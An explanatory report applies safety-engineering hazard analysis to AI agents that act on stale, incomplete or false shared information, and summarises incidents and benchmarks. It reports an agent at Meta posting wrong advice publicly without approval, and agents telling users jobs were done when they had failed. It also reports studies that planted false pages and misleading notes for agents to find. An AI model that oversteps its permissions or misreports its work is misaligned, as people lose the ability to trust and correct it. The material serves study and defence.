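# Hazard analysis for AI agents that act on stale, incomplete or false shared information

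## What is a hazard when an agent acts on information it shares with others?

Hazard analysis is a branch of safety engineering in which engineers work out how a system could cause harm and how to prevent it, ideally before the system goes into use. It has long been applied to aircraft, chemical plants and power stations. AI agents, which are language models that can operate other software, pose a distinct problem because they act on text that others wrote, such as a colleague's note, a status table or a message from another agent. When that text is wrong, an agent can delete, send or publish the wrong thing even when it works exactly as designed.

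An incident at Meta in March 2026 has most of the elements of such a hazard. The Information reported it first, and The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) added the company's response. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The answer was meant only for the engineer, but the agent also posted it on the forum without approval. The advice was wrong. An employee followed it, and for almost two hours Meta staff could open company and user data they were not authorised to see. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the duration as over two hours. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest grade on its scale.

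A person, not the agent, made the change that opened the data. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, emphasized this, telling The Verge that the employee knew the reply came from a bot and that further checks would have avoided the trouble. Meta has an interest in defending its tool, but none of the reports contradicts it on who made the change. The advice was not the only cause: according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's internal report listed additional issues, which it did not specify. Still, posting the answer was also an action, and it put wrong information where colleagues look for help. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety firm RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access, only a human who trusted its output. If a second agent with the right to change access settings had read the post instead, no human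 would have had a chance to check the advice before the data was opened.

### How shared information reaches an agent

An agent is a language model that chooses and makes tool calls in a loop, reading each result before the next step. A tool call is a request to outside software to read or change something. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model combines the user's request with standing instructions into one text, the prompt. The model then outputs either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The software executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model outputs a final message, which can take hundreds of calls for a single user request.

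Because results accumulate in this way, a table row that the agent read at its second step is normally still part of its input at its fortieth. However, Codex condenses the history once it passes a set length, which can drop details. In Bolin's example, the record of each result has only three fields: a type, an identifier for the call, and the output text. No separate field gives the age or author of the information in the output, so the model can learn that a row is three days old only from the row itself or from another call.

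Shared information is anything an agent reads that another agent, person or system wrote and that several parties rely on. It takes several common forms:

- Memory stores hold notes that agents save in one session and read in a later one.
- Status tables record the state of jobs or machines. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for running several coding agents together, describes a shared task list in which each task is pending, in progress or completed.
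- Wikis and other internal documents hold instructions that people wrote for one another, often long before any agent read them.
- Search results bring in pages from a company's files or the open web, chosen by a search engine.
- Messages pass directly from one agent to another. In Anthropic's teams each agent has a mailbox file for them.

One agent's output easily becomes another's input. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes how an engineering leader at the company had one group of agents read a backlog of tasks and score each unowned item for complexity. A second group took the items scored medium or low and wrote the code changes. People reviewed every decision at first, then reviewed less as the agents proved reliable. In such an arrangement, a wrong score can cause harm once the second group uses it to choose its work.

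### Loss, hazard and cause

Safety engineers distinguish losses from the hazards that lead to them. Leveson and Thomas (2018) define both terms in their handbook for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in the commands and feedback between the parts of a system. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, property damage, a leaked secret or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are at their worst. For example, the release of radioactive material from a nuclear power plant is a hazard. Whether anyone dies of it also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which the plant's engineers can't control. The analysis focuses on the release because they can control it.

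In the Meta incident, the potential loss was the misuse or leak of company and user data. The hazard was that unauthorised staff could open the data. It lasted about two hours, and the forum post was one of its causes. Meta says no user data was mishandled, and a source cited by Engadget knew of no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access. If no data was misused or leaked, the hazard occurred without the loss, possibly only through luck. Someone who counts any unauthorised access as a loss would judge the case differently. STPA allows this because stakeholders choose the losses before the analysis begins.

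*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) contrasts the handbook's definition with an older one, under which a hazard is a potential source of harm, typically a component that fails. An outdated wiki page could count as a hazard under the older definition, but there are good reasons to call it a cause instead. The page harms nobody if nobody acts on it, and it can lead to a trivial mistake or a ruinous one, depending on the command that follows. Leveson and Thomas add that an analyst who lists causes such as "brake failure" among the hazards narrows the search at the outset and easily overlooks less obvious ways a car can fail to stop. Likewise, an analyst who writes down "the wiki is out of date" will try to fix the wiki, and may never ask what else could lead an agent to the same harmful command.

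The 2025 paper's first hazard for an agent that handles confidential material is that the agent transmits sensitive data to external entities. This wording rightly leaves the cause open, since the agent could do this because a staff directory still lists a former contractor or because the model makes a mistake. But it names one component, the agent, and the handbook advises that a hazard should describe the system as a whole. "Sensitive data leave the company" would be safer, because it also covers an employee who sends the data on the agent's advice.

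A hazard can arise without any part breaking. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software took the false signals for a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as expected and the software met its requirements, but the craft was lost because the software applied a correct rule to a false report. An agent can go wrong the same way if it deletes a file because a table wrongly lists it as obsolete.

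A hazard's severity is how bad the loss is if it happens. Risk combines severity with likelihood, so a mild daily loss and a once-in-a-century catastrophe can have equal risk. Few people would treat them alike, so it helps to record severity separately. Severity labels from different companies are not directly comparable, because SEV1 is the second-highest grade at Meta, while "Sev 1" is the highest at Amazon.

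### Stale, incomplete and false information

Stale information was once true, but the world has changed since. Amazon had a case in the same month as Meta's. After a series of outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that one of them involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. As at Meta, a human took the final step. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI and blamed its own systems for letting one team's error spread too far. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a different account from the Financial Times, which saw an internal document that originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting for which Amazon staff had prepared the document. The two accounts differ on how many outages involved AI, but Amazon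 itself disclosed the role of the outdated wiki.

Status tables written by agents go stale too. According to Anthropic's list of known limitations for its agent teams, agents sometimes fail to mark a finished task as completed, which holds up every task that depends on it. The software locks the file when an agent claims a task, which prevents two agents from claiming the same task at once but doesn't ensure that an agent records when it has finished.

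Incomplete information is true but lacks something the decision needs. Agents are especially exposed to it because they depend on what people write down. Anthropic tells its customers that private messages and hallway conversations give an agent no context: "if it's not written down and accessible, it doesn't exist." Information can also be lost between agents. In Anthropic's agent teams, a new agent receives a written assignment from the lead agent but not the lead's conversation with the user. If the user has told the lead to leave a certain folder alone and the lead omits this from the assignment, the new agent's instructions are true and reasonable but lack the warning. Whether information is complete depends on the decision, so a note that suffices for restarting a machine may fall well short of what someone should know before wiping it.

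False information was never true. It may be an honest mistake, such as a typo or a guess that somebody recorded as fact, or it may be deliberate, such as text that an attacker plants for an agent to find.

All three differ from hallucination, in which a model invents facts unprompted, because the error is already in the text the agent reads rather than first appearing in the model's output. An investigator can usually tell the two apart by checking whether the wrong claim appears in a log of the agent's tool results. Some cases involve both. Amazon's tool "inferred" its advice from the old wiki, and that wording allows for a second error in the inference. The Meta case can't be classified. Futurism called it partly a hallucination, but neither The Information nor The Verge explained why the advice was wrong, and it could equally have come from an old document. Once an agent writes an invented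 fact into a shared table, it becomes false shared information for every later reader.

### An invented example: server 7

In this invented example, an agent looks after an online shop's servers. It reads a status table written by staff and other agents, and it has three tools: `read_status` checks a server directly to see whether it is running, `restart_server` restarts it, and `delete_server` permanently removes it and everything on its disk. The shop's manager asks the agent to clear out servers that are no longer needed. A three-day-old row in the table lists server 7 as "retired".

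| Variant | The truth about server 7 | What deletion does |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | Staff retired it three days ago but put it back into service yesterday | Removes a working server |
| Incomplete | Staff did retire it, but the row omits that it holds the only copy of the shop's orders | Destroys the orders |
| False | It never left service; another agent guessed "retired" and wrote the guess into the table | Removes a working server |

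The agent reads the same row in every variant, so it can't tell them apart from the table alone. Calling `read_status` would expose the stale row and the false one by showing that the server is running. In the incomplete variant, the same call would make matters worse by showing that the server is idle, which appears to confirm the row. The agent would then delete the orders with more apparent support for doing so.

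The shop wants to avoid two losses: customers being unable to buy, and order records being lost for good. The hazard, stated without its cause, is that the shop lacks a server or data it still needs. The wrong row creates this hazard only once the agent acts on it by deleting the server. If the manager had only asked how many servers the shop owns, the agent would have returned a wrong number. A needless restart of a working server would have caused a short interruption. Whether the deletion leads to a loss also depends on traffic, which the remaining servers may be able to handle at four in the morning but not on the busiest shopping day of the year.

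An analysis of this agent has three tasks. The first is to identify the hazards and how they could arise, which STPA does by examining each command in the contexts where it would do harm. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards. With three tools, the commands are also quick to list, though an agent that can combine tools freely may find sequences that nobody listed.

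The second task is to rank the findings of the first. Destroying the only copy of the orders should rank far above an unnecessary restart, even if unnecessary restarts are much more common.

The third is to protect against the hazards that matter most. The handbook does this by inverting each hazard to get a requirement. In this case, the shop must keep every server and all data it still needs. A second requirement covers the case where the first fails. If something needed does disappear, the staff must find out and be able to restore it. Neither requirement prescribes a remedy. An expiry date on table rows, a second check before deletion and a backup on another machine could each help, but only the backup would let the staff restore the orders once the agent had deleted server 7.

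## How do agents behave when the information is out of date?

Whether an agent acts on an outdated entry depends heavily on what else it can see. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested this with 300 short scenarios. In one, an assistant has to book a meeting room, and the right choice is Room B. The researchers ran every scenario with no note in the assistant's memory, with a correct note (Room B), with an outdated note (Room A) and with both notes. The model chose from three answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

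Half of the scenarios form the Benefit suite, in which the note is the only part of the prompt that gives the answer. A typical request is to book the user's usual airline. The other half form the Safety suite, in which the prompt also contains the current value, such as a dated calendar entry for Room B, so the model could do the task without the note.

Hu and Ramachandran used two measures:

- reliance = P(answer = outdated value)
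- accuracy change = accuracy with the note − accuracy without a note

Reliance measures a model's behaviour, while the change in accuracy measures the resulting damage. A model can rely heavily on outdated information yet lose little accuracy if it could only have guessed without that information.

The main tests used four sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's openly available model family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All four are far smaller than the leading commercial models. The calendar entry was fixed text in the prompt rather than the result of a live tool call, so the models could not check anything. The results show how models weigh information already in the prompt, which is only part of what an agent does.

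### When the outdated entry is all the agent has

In the Benefit suite, reliance on the outdated note was 0.92 for the smallest model, 0.99 for the next and 1.00 for the two largest. Accuracy fell by 0.33 to 0.37, to almost zero. Meta's Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters behaved the same way, with reliance of 0.96 and 1.00.

Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, which seems a little harsh. The models had no sign that the note was out of date, and the same behaviour gave them an accuracy of 0.94 or more when the note was correct. Still, the result shows that they act on such a note by default. If an outdated row is the only thing an agent reads about a server, an analyst should assume that the agent will act on it.

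The Amazon outage that involved an outdated wiki may be a real case of this kind. Amazon said it had since updated its internal guidance, but it didn't say how old the page was or whether the tool could have found something newer, so outsiders can't tell which feature of the page led to the bad advice. They also don't know how much damage the advice did. Roytburg describes an outage that kept shoppers out of checkout for six hours that month, but doesn't link it to the wiki.

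### When the agent can see the current value too

In the Safety suite, a plainly outdated note misled only the smallest of the four models, which followed it in 19% of cases. Hu and Ramachandran then made the note more plausible in three steps, for example by giving it a later date than the calendar entry. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, followed the plainly outdated note in 0% of cases and the three more plausible versions in 2%, 94% and 100%. Its accuracy fell from perfect to zero, although the right answer was in the prompt throughout. The smallest model's rate rose only from 19% to 63%. A test that used only the plainly outdated note would have made the largest model look safe, even though it did worst at the final level.

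To find out what made the note convincing, the researchers tested all 16 combinations of four of its features. The table shows how much each feature changed reliance, averaged over the settings of the other three. A value of +0.56 means 56 more outdated answers per hundred.

| Change to the outdated note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the heading that marks it as a note | +0.23 | +0.39 | +0.30 | +0.32 |
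| Dating it later than the current value | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.52 | +0.56 |
| Attributing it to an official source | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Placing it first | +0.22 | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.11 |

The date had the strongest effect on the two larger models. Reliance jumped once the note was a single day newer than the calendar entry, and a longer gap added little. The larger models could read the dates correctly when asked, so they may have followed the dates more consistently because they understood them better, though the experiment can't prove this. The two larger Llama models also responded most strongly to a later date.

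Preferring the newest entry is normally a sensible rule, and many people would also have chosen Room A. The rule fails here because the date did not show how old the information was. This can easily happen in a shared table when an agent copies old rows into a new file or re-saves a row after correcting a typo. The row gets today's date even if nobody has looked at the server. A date is useful evidence only if it records when somebody last checked the fact.

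Agents also follow wrong information when it comes from a document instead of memory. Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong item both ways. The three smaller models followed it more often when it was presented as a document, and the largest showed no clear difference. Wikis and search results therefore deserve the same scrutiny as agent memory.

An outdated value can mislead a model even when the prompt explains how to tell which value is newer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models numbered statements and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one. For each of 74 questions, the model first saw the latest statement and three unrelated ones. Replacing one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the answer reduced accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and from 100% to 87.8%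 for Qwen3 with 14 billion. All 50 answers that changed from right to wrong gave the obsolete value.

Some of that effect probably comes from the choice of facts. In one item, the old statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the "update" falsely names Thomas Kyd. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have fallen back on what they had learned in training. An update about a company's own servers would not conflict with training in this way.

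A model can fail to use the latest information even when the search returns it. When Poikarayil and colleagues let the search step return about eight times as much text, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 45% to 32%, even though the latest statement was among the results every time. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested agents that used tools and found that they acted on the correct latest value in only 30 of the 55 episodes in which the search had returned it.

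There is little evidence that longer reasoning helps. Hu and Ramachandran found no improvement when they turned on Qwen3's thinking mode, but they tested it on the Benefit suite, where reasoning could not have revealed the current value. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports a fairer test, in which the current fact was available. On 50 questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 84% without reasoning and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

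### When nobody says that the entry has expired

People rarely say when something they wrote earlier is no longer true. A user who told an assistant that he cycles to work may mention months later that he has broken his leg, and never bring up the bicycle. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind, hidden in conversation logs of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In half of them, the later remark concerns the same fact as the earlier one, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, the later remark reports a different change that undermines the earlier fact, as the broken leg does.

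Chao and colleagues asked about each scenario in three ways:

- A direct question: does the user still commute by bicycle?
- A request with the old fact built in: since the user rides every day, draw up a maintenance plan.
- A request that mentions neither fact: suggest a commute for this week.

The best of the ordinary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 55.2% of these probes, and GPT-5.4 passed 15.7%. Newer models have come out since, so these scores are a poor guide to the best current systems, but the differences between the probes are more informative. When the later remark concerned the same fact, Gemini recognised the change in 92% of direct questions but applied it in only 71% of open requests. When the request assumed the old fact, Gemini resisted that assumption in 30% of cases. When Gemini had to work out the change from its consequences, the three figures were 69%, 55% and 14%.

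The weak result on built-in assumptions matters for agents because instructions often contain them. For example, "Delete the retired servers, starting with server 7" implies that server 7 is retired. An agent might correctly answer that server 7 is still in use if the manager asked, but delete it anyway when given this instruction.

Failure to find the newer information explains only part of this. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system that stores and retrieves notes for a model. For the requests worded as if the old fact were still true, LightMem retrieved the newer evidence in 77.5% of cases, but the final answer was still wrong in 99% of those cases. The problem began when the system stored the new evidence. Even when it found the related old entry, it classified that entry as needing an update in only 3.3% of cases. Both entries then stayed in memory, with nothing to indicate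 which was current.

### When the current value is one call away

An agent with live tools can look up what it doesn't know, but it may not do so. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six short notes about a business and let them open the source records of only two. According to one note, a discount had lost customers and nobody should use it again. A newer record, visible to any model that opened the note's source, lifted the ban.

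The six models in the main run, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, opened the source of the ban in about a fifth of episodes, and 77.3% of their decisions followed the outdated note. Ten further models followed it in 63% of episodes. In all 32 main-run episodes in which a model chose to open the source, it made the decision that the newer record supported. When Nakayashiki reassigned one of the two lookups to that source, decisions in line with the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The models could use the correction once they had it, but they usually used their lookups elsewhere.

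The wording of the note partly explains why the models did not check the source more often. With the bad outcome and the ban removed from the text, they opened the same source in 66.9% of cases, so a statement that sounds settled seems to discourage checking. The tight budget also mattered. With four lookups instead of two, the models opened the source in 88.7% of episodes. The error was also fairly mild, since an outdated ban makes an agent miss an opportunity. Nakayashiki did not test an outdated permission, such as a note that a server is safe to delete, which models might treat differently.

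Past success can discourage checking as well. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, gave six models live tools for a calendar, a task list and a mail client. After an agent had completed one task, the researchers changed a detail of the tool without telling the agent. In one case, they renamed the calendar's field for participants from `attendees` to `guests`. The tool's description listed the new name, but agents kept using the old one. The calendar accepted the request and saved the event without participants.

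With complete documentation, agents new to the task succeeded in 88 to 100% of cases, depending on the type of change, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26 to 49%. In a harder version, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, for instance that priority runs from 1 to 4 without saying which end is urgent. Experience raised success in this version from 63% to 100% while it was still valid, but lowered it to 23% after a change. In a variant where the new task depended on the earlier ones, more practice reduced success after a change, from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten.

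Much of this outdated knowledge was private to the agent, but it can easily become shared. When Xu and colleagues asked the agents to write notes for later sessions, 60 to 73% of the files recorded the old field or value. The effect of memory depends on the model. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where some commands stopped working partway through a task, a memory store cut calls to those commands from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B but raised them from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

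An outdated entry does less damage if following it produces an obvious failure. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three outdated lines from the instruction files of real software projects, which coding agents read at the start of every session. Each line named a file or folder that had since moved. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed bugs in those projects. They used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and an outdated procedure in 55 of 80, but never went to an outdated code location in 84 runs. The task made the difference, because every fix ends with running the tests, whereas none of the bugs required the file at the old location.

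The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, because the folder no longer existed and they had to look elsewhere. But in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the finished fix ran no tests, and the software reported the call as successful. No agent corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Nobody had asked them to maintain the documentation, but the next agent will read the same line and make the same mistake. The agents mentioned the problem in their final message to the user in only 21 of the 133 runs where they used an outdated line.

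### Warning the agent or removing the old entry

A warning that information is out of date helps little unless the agent checks the source again. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, changed files just after an agent had read them, then graded its answers to 40 questions against the new contents. Claude Sonnet 5 got 20 right, GLM 5.2 got 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 24, while all three got 40 when the files stayed the same. A one-line alert that a file had changed raised the scores to 26, 23 and 31. After the alert, GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file, but in only 6 of the other 22. When software repaired the outdated text in the prompt, or removed it and made the agent read the file again, all three models scored 40.

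Xu and colleagues found much the same with their altered tools. A notice that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation lowered success to 29% when placed among the agent's general instructions, but raised it to 99% when placed next to the request. The second placement worked only when the documentation contained the answer. Telling the agent to read back what it had saved was more dependable. It succeeded 91% of the time with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but took more than twice as many model calls.

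Hu and Ramachandran gave models an outdated and a current item, first unlabelled, then labelled with source and date, and finally with the outdated item deleted. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.95 and then to 1.00, while the smallest model's rose from 0.49 to 0.79 and then to 0.95. Correct dates therefore helped the larger model a great deal, although wrong dates had misled it. A plain-language instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect, and in some settings it increased reliance on the old value.

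Deletion is a best case, because the researchers knew which item was outdated. A working system has to identify outdated items itself, either with age limits and version checks or by judging their content. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that judges content, called CUPMEM. When new information arrives, it searches for older entries that might be affected, including entries on related subjects. A language model then decides whether to keep each entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current state is unknown. When answering later questions, CUPMEM treats only active entries as current facts and rejects requests that assume a stale entry is still true.

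With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, CUPMEM raised the overall STALE score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It resisted built-in assumptions in 78% of one kind of scenario and 75% of the other, compared with 0% for the plain model. On open requests, though, it scored only 32% and 43%, below the 71% and 55% that Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved without it. Marking an entry as stale evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will act on the new state. The same team designed both CUPMEM and the benchmark, so the gain needs confirmation on other data.

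### What to vary in a test

An analyst who tests the invented shop's agent with a three-day-old row saying "retired" and a clear message that server 7 is back will probably see it pass. The dangerous versions look different:

| Cue | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The row is older than the live status | Someone re-saved the row today |
| Wording | "Idle since Monday" | "Retired, no further use" |
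| Request | "Is server 7 still in use?" | "Delete the retired servers, starting with server 7" |
| Sign of the change | A message that server 7 is back | New orders in server 7's log |
| Result of a wrong command | An error message | A normal confirmation |
| Agent's history | Its first clean-up | Its eleventh, after ten without trouble |

The date should come first, because it changed one model from never following the old note to always following it. The evidence for this effect comes from small models and fixed prompts, so it is worth repeating the test on the model the shop will use. The row on wording goes a little beyond the data, because Nakayashiki compared notes with and without a ban, not firm and tentative versions of the same claim.

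The cues are worth testing in combination. In Hu and Ramachandran's experiments, restoring the heading that marked the text as a note removed the jump caused by a later date. A test that changed only the date under a clear heading would have missed the danger.

The agent should also build up its history by doing the earlier tasks itself. Xu and colleagues found that, after a change, agents succeeded in 88% of cases when the researchers had written the history and included a step that checked the result, but in only 46% when the history came from the agents' own earlier work. Agents given the researchers' history copied the checking step along with everything else, so a hand-written history that includes such a step can hide most of the problem.

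To find out whether a job was done, the analyst has to check the server rather than the agent's last message. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agents in *Experience Rot* told the user that the job was done.

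## How do agents behave when the information is incomplete or false?

An agent can usually look up a newer version of an outdated entry, but a false entry may have no corrected version, so the agent has to notice that other sources disagree with it. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested whether agents that search the web notice such disagreements.

Shah and Ozgur used GPT-5 to generate four small imitations of the web, with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The laws, companies and court cases were fictional, so models could not answer questions about them from memory. They also dropped every question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions. An agent had up to 100 rounds in which it could open any article and run searches that returned ten results each. The prompt warned that some articles might be false and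 recommended comparing several.

### One false page at the top of the results

In half the runs, Shah and Ozgur placed a single false article at the top of the first list of results and left all the true articles available. One question asked for the maximum fine for running an unlicensed agent in financial markets under a fictional law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that didn't exist, and made the true figure look stale by claiming it came from a draft that lawmakers had since amended.

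| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by the most percentage points because it was the highest to begin with, but every model in the table lost about two thirds or more of its correct answers. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost no questions correctly even without the false page.

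The agents hardly searched any further when the false page was there. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls per question with it and 6.45 without it. On the question about the fine, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with a stated confidence of 90%. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million. A rule that an agent must open at least three sources would address GPT-4o's failure but not GPT-5's.

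People using the same search tool did far better, scoring 98% without the false page and 93% with it on a sample of 50 questions. The sample was small, and each question appeared in both conditions, so some people may have remembered their earlier answer. Still, the result shows that the true articles contained enough information to answer the questions.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents trust whichever page is ranked first. They only tested the false page in the top position, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of a well-written falsehood. All six models date from August 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more careful. An analyst can settle both points for a particular agent by repeating the test with the false page lower in the list.

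### When each agent holds part of the facts

Agents that work in groups may each have too little information to recognise a false claim. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OffQuery, a benchmark for studying this problem, with 1,310 medical cases and 93 cases about disasters such as wildfires. The researchers split a complete and correct description of each case among the agents. In a medical case, every agent sees the patient's age, sex and main complaint, while each other category of information, such as medication, laboratory results or scans, goes to only one agent. Together the agents have the full description, and only the shared details are repeated.

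The researchers then put a false statement in one agent's private notes and added false information to the text that all agents shared. Both supported the same wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote them to be believable to an agent that saw only part of the description, but anyone with the complete description could refute them.

Wan and colleagues scored each group on three tasks. They tested each of seven models on three sets of cases, two medical and one on disasters.

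| Task | Average over 21 combinations | GPT-5 on the first medical set |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the bad source: name the agent with the false notes | 14.3% | 10.9% |
| Rebuilding the shared record: keep the true facts and leave out the false ones | 43.1% | 33.2% |
| Answering the question: choose the right option | 64.7% | 86.2% |

The first score is no better than guessing. The two medical sets averaged 7.44 and 7.55 agents per case, so a random pick would be right about 13% of the time. The disaster set averaged 5.55 agents, so a random pick would be right about 18% of the time. Averaged over the three sets, guessing would score about 15%, slightly more than the groups achieved. GPT-5 scored a little below chance, even though it answered most of the medical questions correctly.

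The second score is the share of individual facts that the group handled correctly, so a group loses points for dropping a true fact or keeping a false one. Even a setup with access to the complete correct description scored only about 88%, so 100% is not a realistic ceiling. A language model did the marking, and on a sample of facts it agreed with one human annotator 88% of the time and with another 84%.

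Using a larger model mainly improved the answers. On the first medical set, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters answered 25.6% of questions correctly, and the version with 235 billion answered 66.4% correctly. The score for the shared record rose only from 31.7% to 41.5%, and the score for finding the bad source fell slightly. A company that upgraded its model because of wrong answers could therefore get much better answers but still have nearly the same false records.

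### A right answer can leave a wrong record

Wan and colleagues call it an off-query failure when a group of agents answers the current question correctly but leaves false information in the record for the next reader. In the invented shop, a manager might ask a group of agents which server handles payments. They answer correctly and save a summary of their discussion, which also wrongly lists server 7 as retired. Nobody notices because the question had nothing to do with server 7. The next day, another agent reads the summary while clearing out old servers.

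The agents' explanations fit this account. False facts appeared in 61 to 72% of the explanations for wrong decisions, but in only 14 to 19% of those for right ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's explanation doesn't reliably show what drove its decision. In a more direct test, the researchers gave a single model the whole record and gradually replaced false facts with true ones, and accuracy generally rose.

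Wan and colleagues tested what happens when someone uses more of the record. They took 100 medical cases in which the group had answered correctly but false information remained in the record. A standard test would have marked all of these cases as successes. They then asked for a broader clinical plan covering the diagnosis, the main alternatives, immediate treatment and next steps. In 43% of cases, the plan was inconsistent with one that a model drew up from the correct record. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation, since a model can give two different plans for the same patient.

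An analyst therefore has to check what a group of agents writes down as well as its answers. If checking everything is impractical, it makes sense to start with the entries that another agent could act on.

### True facts can get lost too

Records also go wrong when nobody supplies anything false. Wan and colleagues separated the effects by giving GPT-4o the same medical cases with different parts of the problem removed. These are the results for the second medical set, in which the original shared text was not enough for GPT-4o to answer:

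| Condition | Shared record | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete correct description | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| True facts split among agents | 58.3% | 79.7% |
| Split, with one misled agent | 56.0% | 71.4% |
| Split, with false additions to the shared text | 29.6% | 67.1% |
| Split, with both | 28.7% | 62.7% |

Splitting true information among the agents lowered the record's score by about 30 points, but the answers' score by only 11. Together, the agents held every fact the record needed, but some of those facts never reached it. Wan and colleagues compare this with a well-known finding that people in groups often fail to pool what each member knows separately. In the shop, one agent may know that server 7 holds the only copy of the orders, yet the summary may omit that fact.

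A misled agent lowered the record's score by only two more points, but false additions to the shared text roughly halved the score. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o wrote the two kinds of false information in different ways, and the shared text may have contained more of it. Another plausible reason for the larger drop is that every agent reads the shared text and so starts from the same error.

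The order in which agents read things also mattered. In one experiment, agents saw the shared text before their discussion, and in another they discussed their private notes first and saw the shared text afterwards. Early access helped little when the text was correct and consistently lowered performance when it was false. Letting agents gather their own evidence before they open the shared summary may therefore be an easy improvement for some teams.

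### Repairing the record

Wan and colleagues also propose a repair method, ReGround, which makes the group settle its conflicts before it relies on the shared text. It works as follows:

1. The system hides the shared text and has each agent list the facts in its private notes.
2. A model picks the two agents whose facts conflict most, for instance because one lists a temperature of 39 °C and the other lists no fever.
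3. The other agents supply evidence for and against both sides. A model acting as judge then marks one of the two as a suspect. The system repeats this until it has three suspects.
4. A model compares each suspect's facts with those of the agents outside the group of suspects, scores their consistency from 1 to 5, and uses the scores to identify the misled agent.
5. The system splits the shared text into single facts and checks each against the trusted notes. It deletes whatever the notes contradict or don't support.
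6. It combines what remains with the trusted private facts and answers from the new record.

ReGround improved all three scores in every one of the 21 combinations. The relative gains averaged 309.0% for finding the bad source, 82.9% for the shared record and 17.6% for the answers. The first figure looks enormous because the groups started at the level of guessing. Averages of the published scores give a clearer picture:

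| Task | Standard group | ReGround | Complete correct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the bad source | 14% | 58% | 75% |
| Rebuilding the shared record | 43% | 74% | 88% |
| Answering the question | 65% | 74% | 87% |

Even with ReGround, the system accused the wrong agent in about four cases out of ten. The record improved far more than the answers did, so a team that measured only answers would miss most of the benefit. Among seven ways of organising the agents, ReGround gave the best answers on all three sets with both models in the comparison, though the margin was sometimes small. With Gemini 3.5 Flash on the second medical set, ReGround scored 87.1%, compared with 86.5% for a setup in which one agent managed the others.

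The main tests suited ReGround because exactly one agent was misled and the method looks for exactly one. Wan and colleagues also tested harder cases. ReGround raised performance from 45.2% to 60.8% when several agents were misled, and from 26.4% to 49.7% when the misleading information was spread across agents. About half of the results in this last, hardest condition were still wrong.

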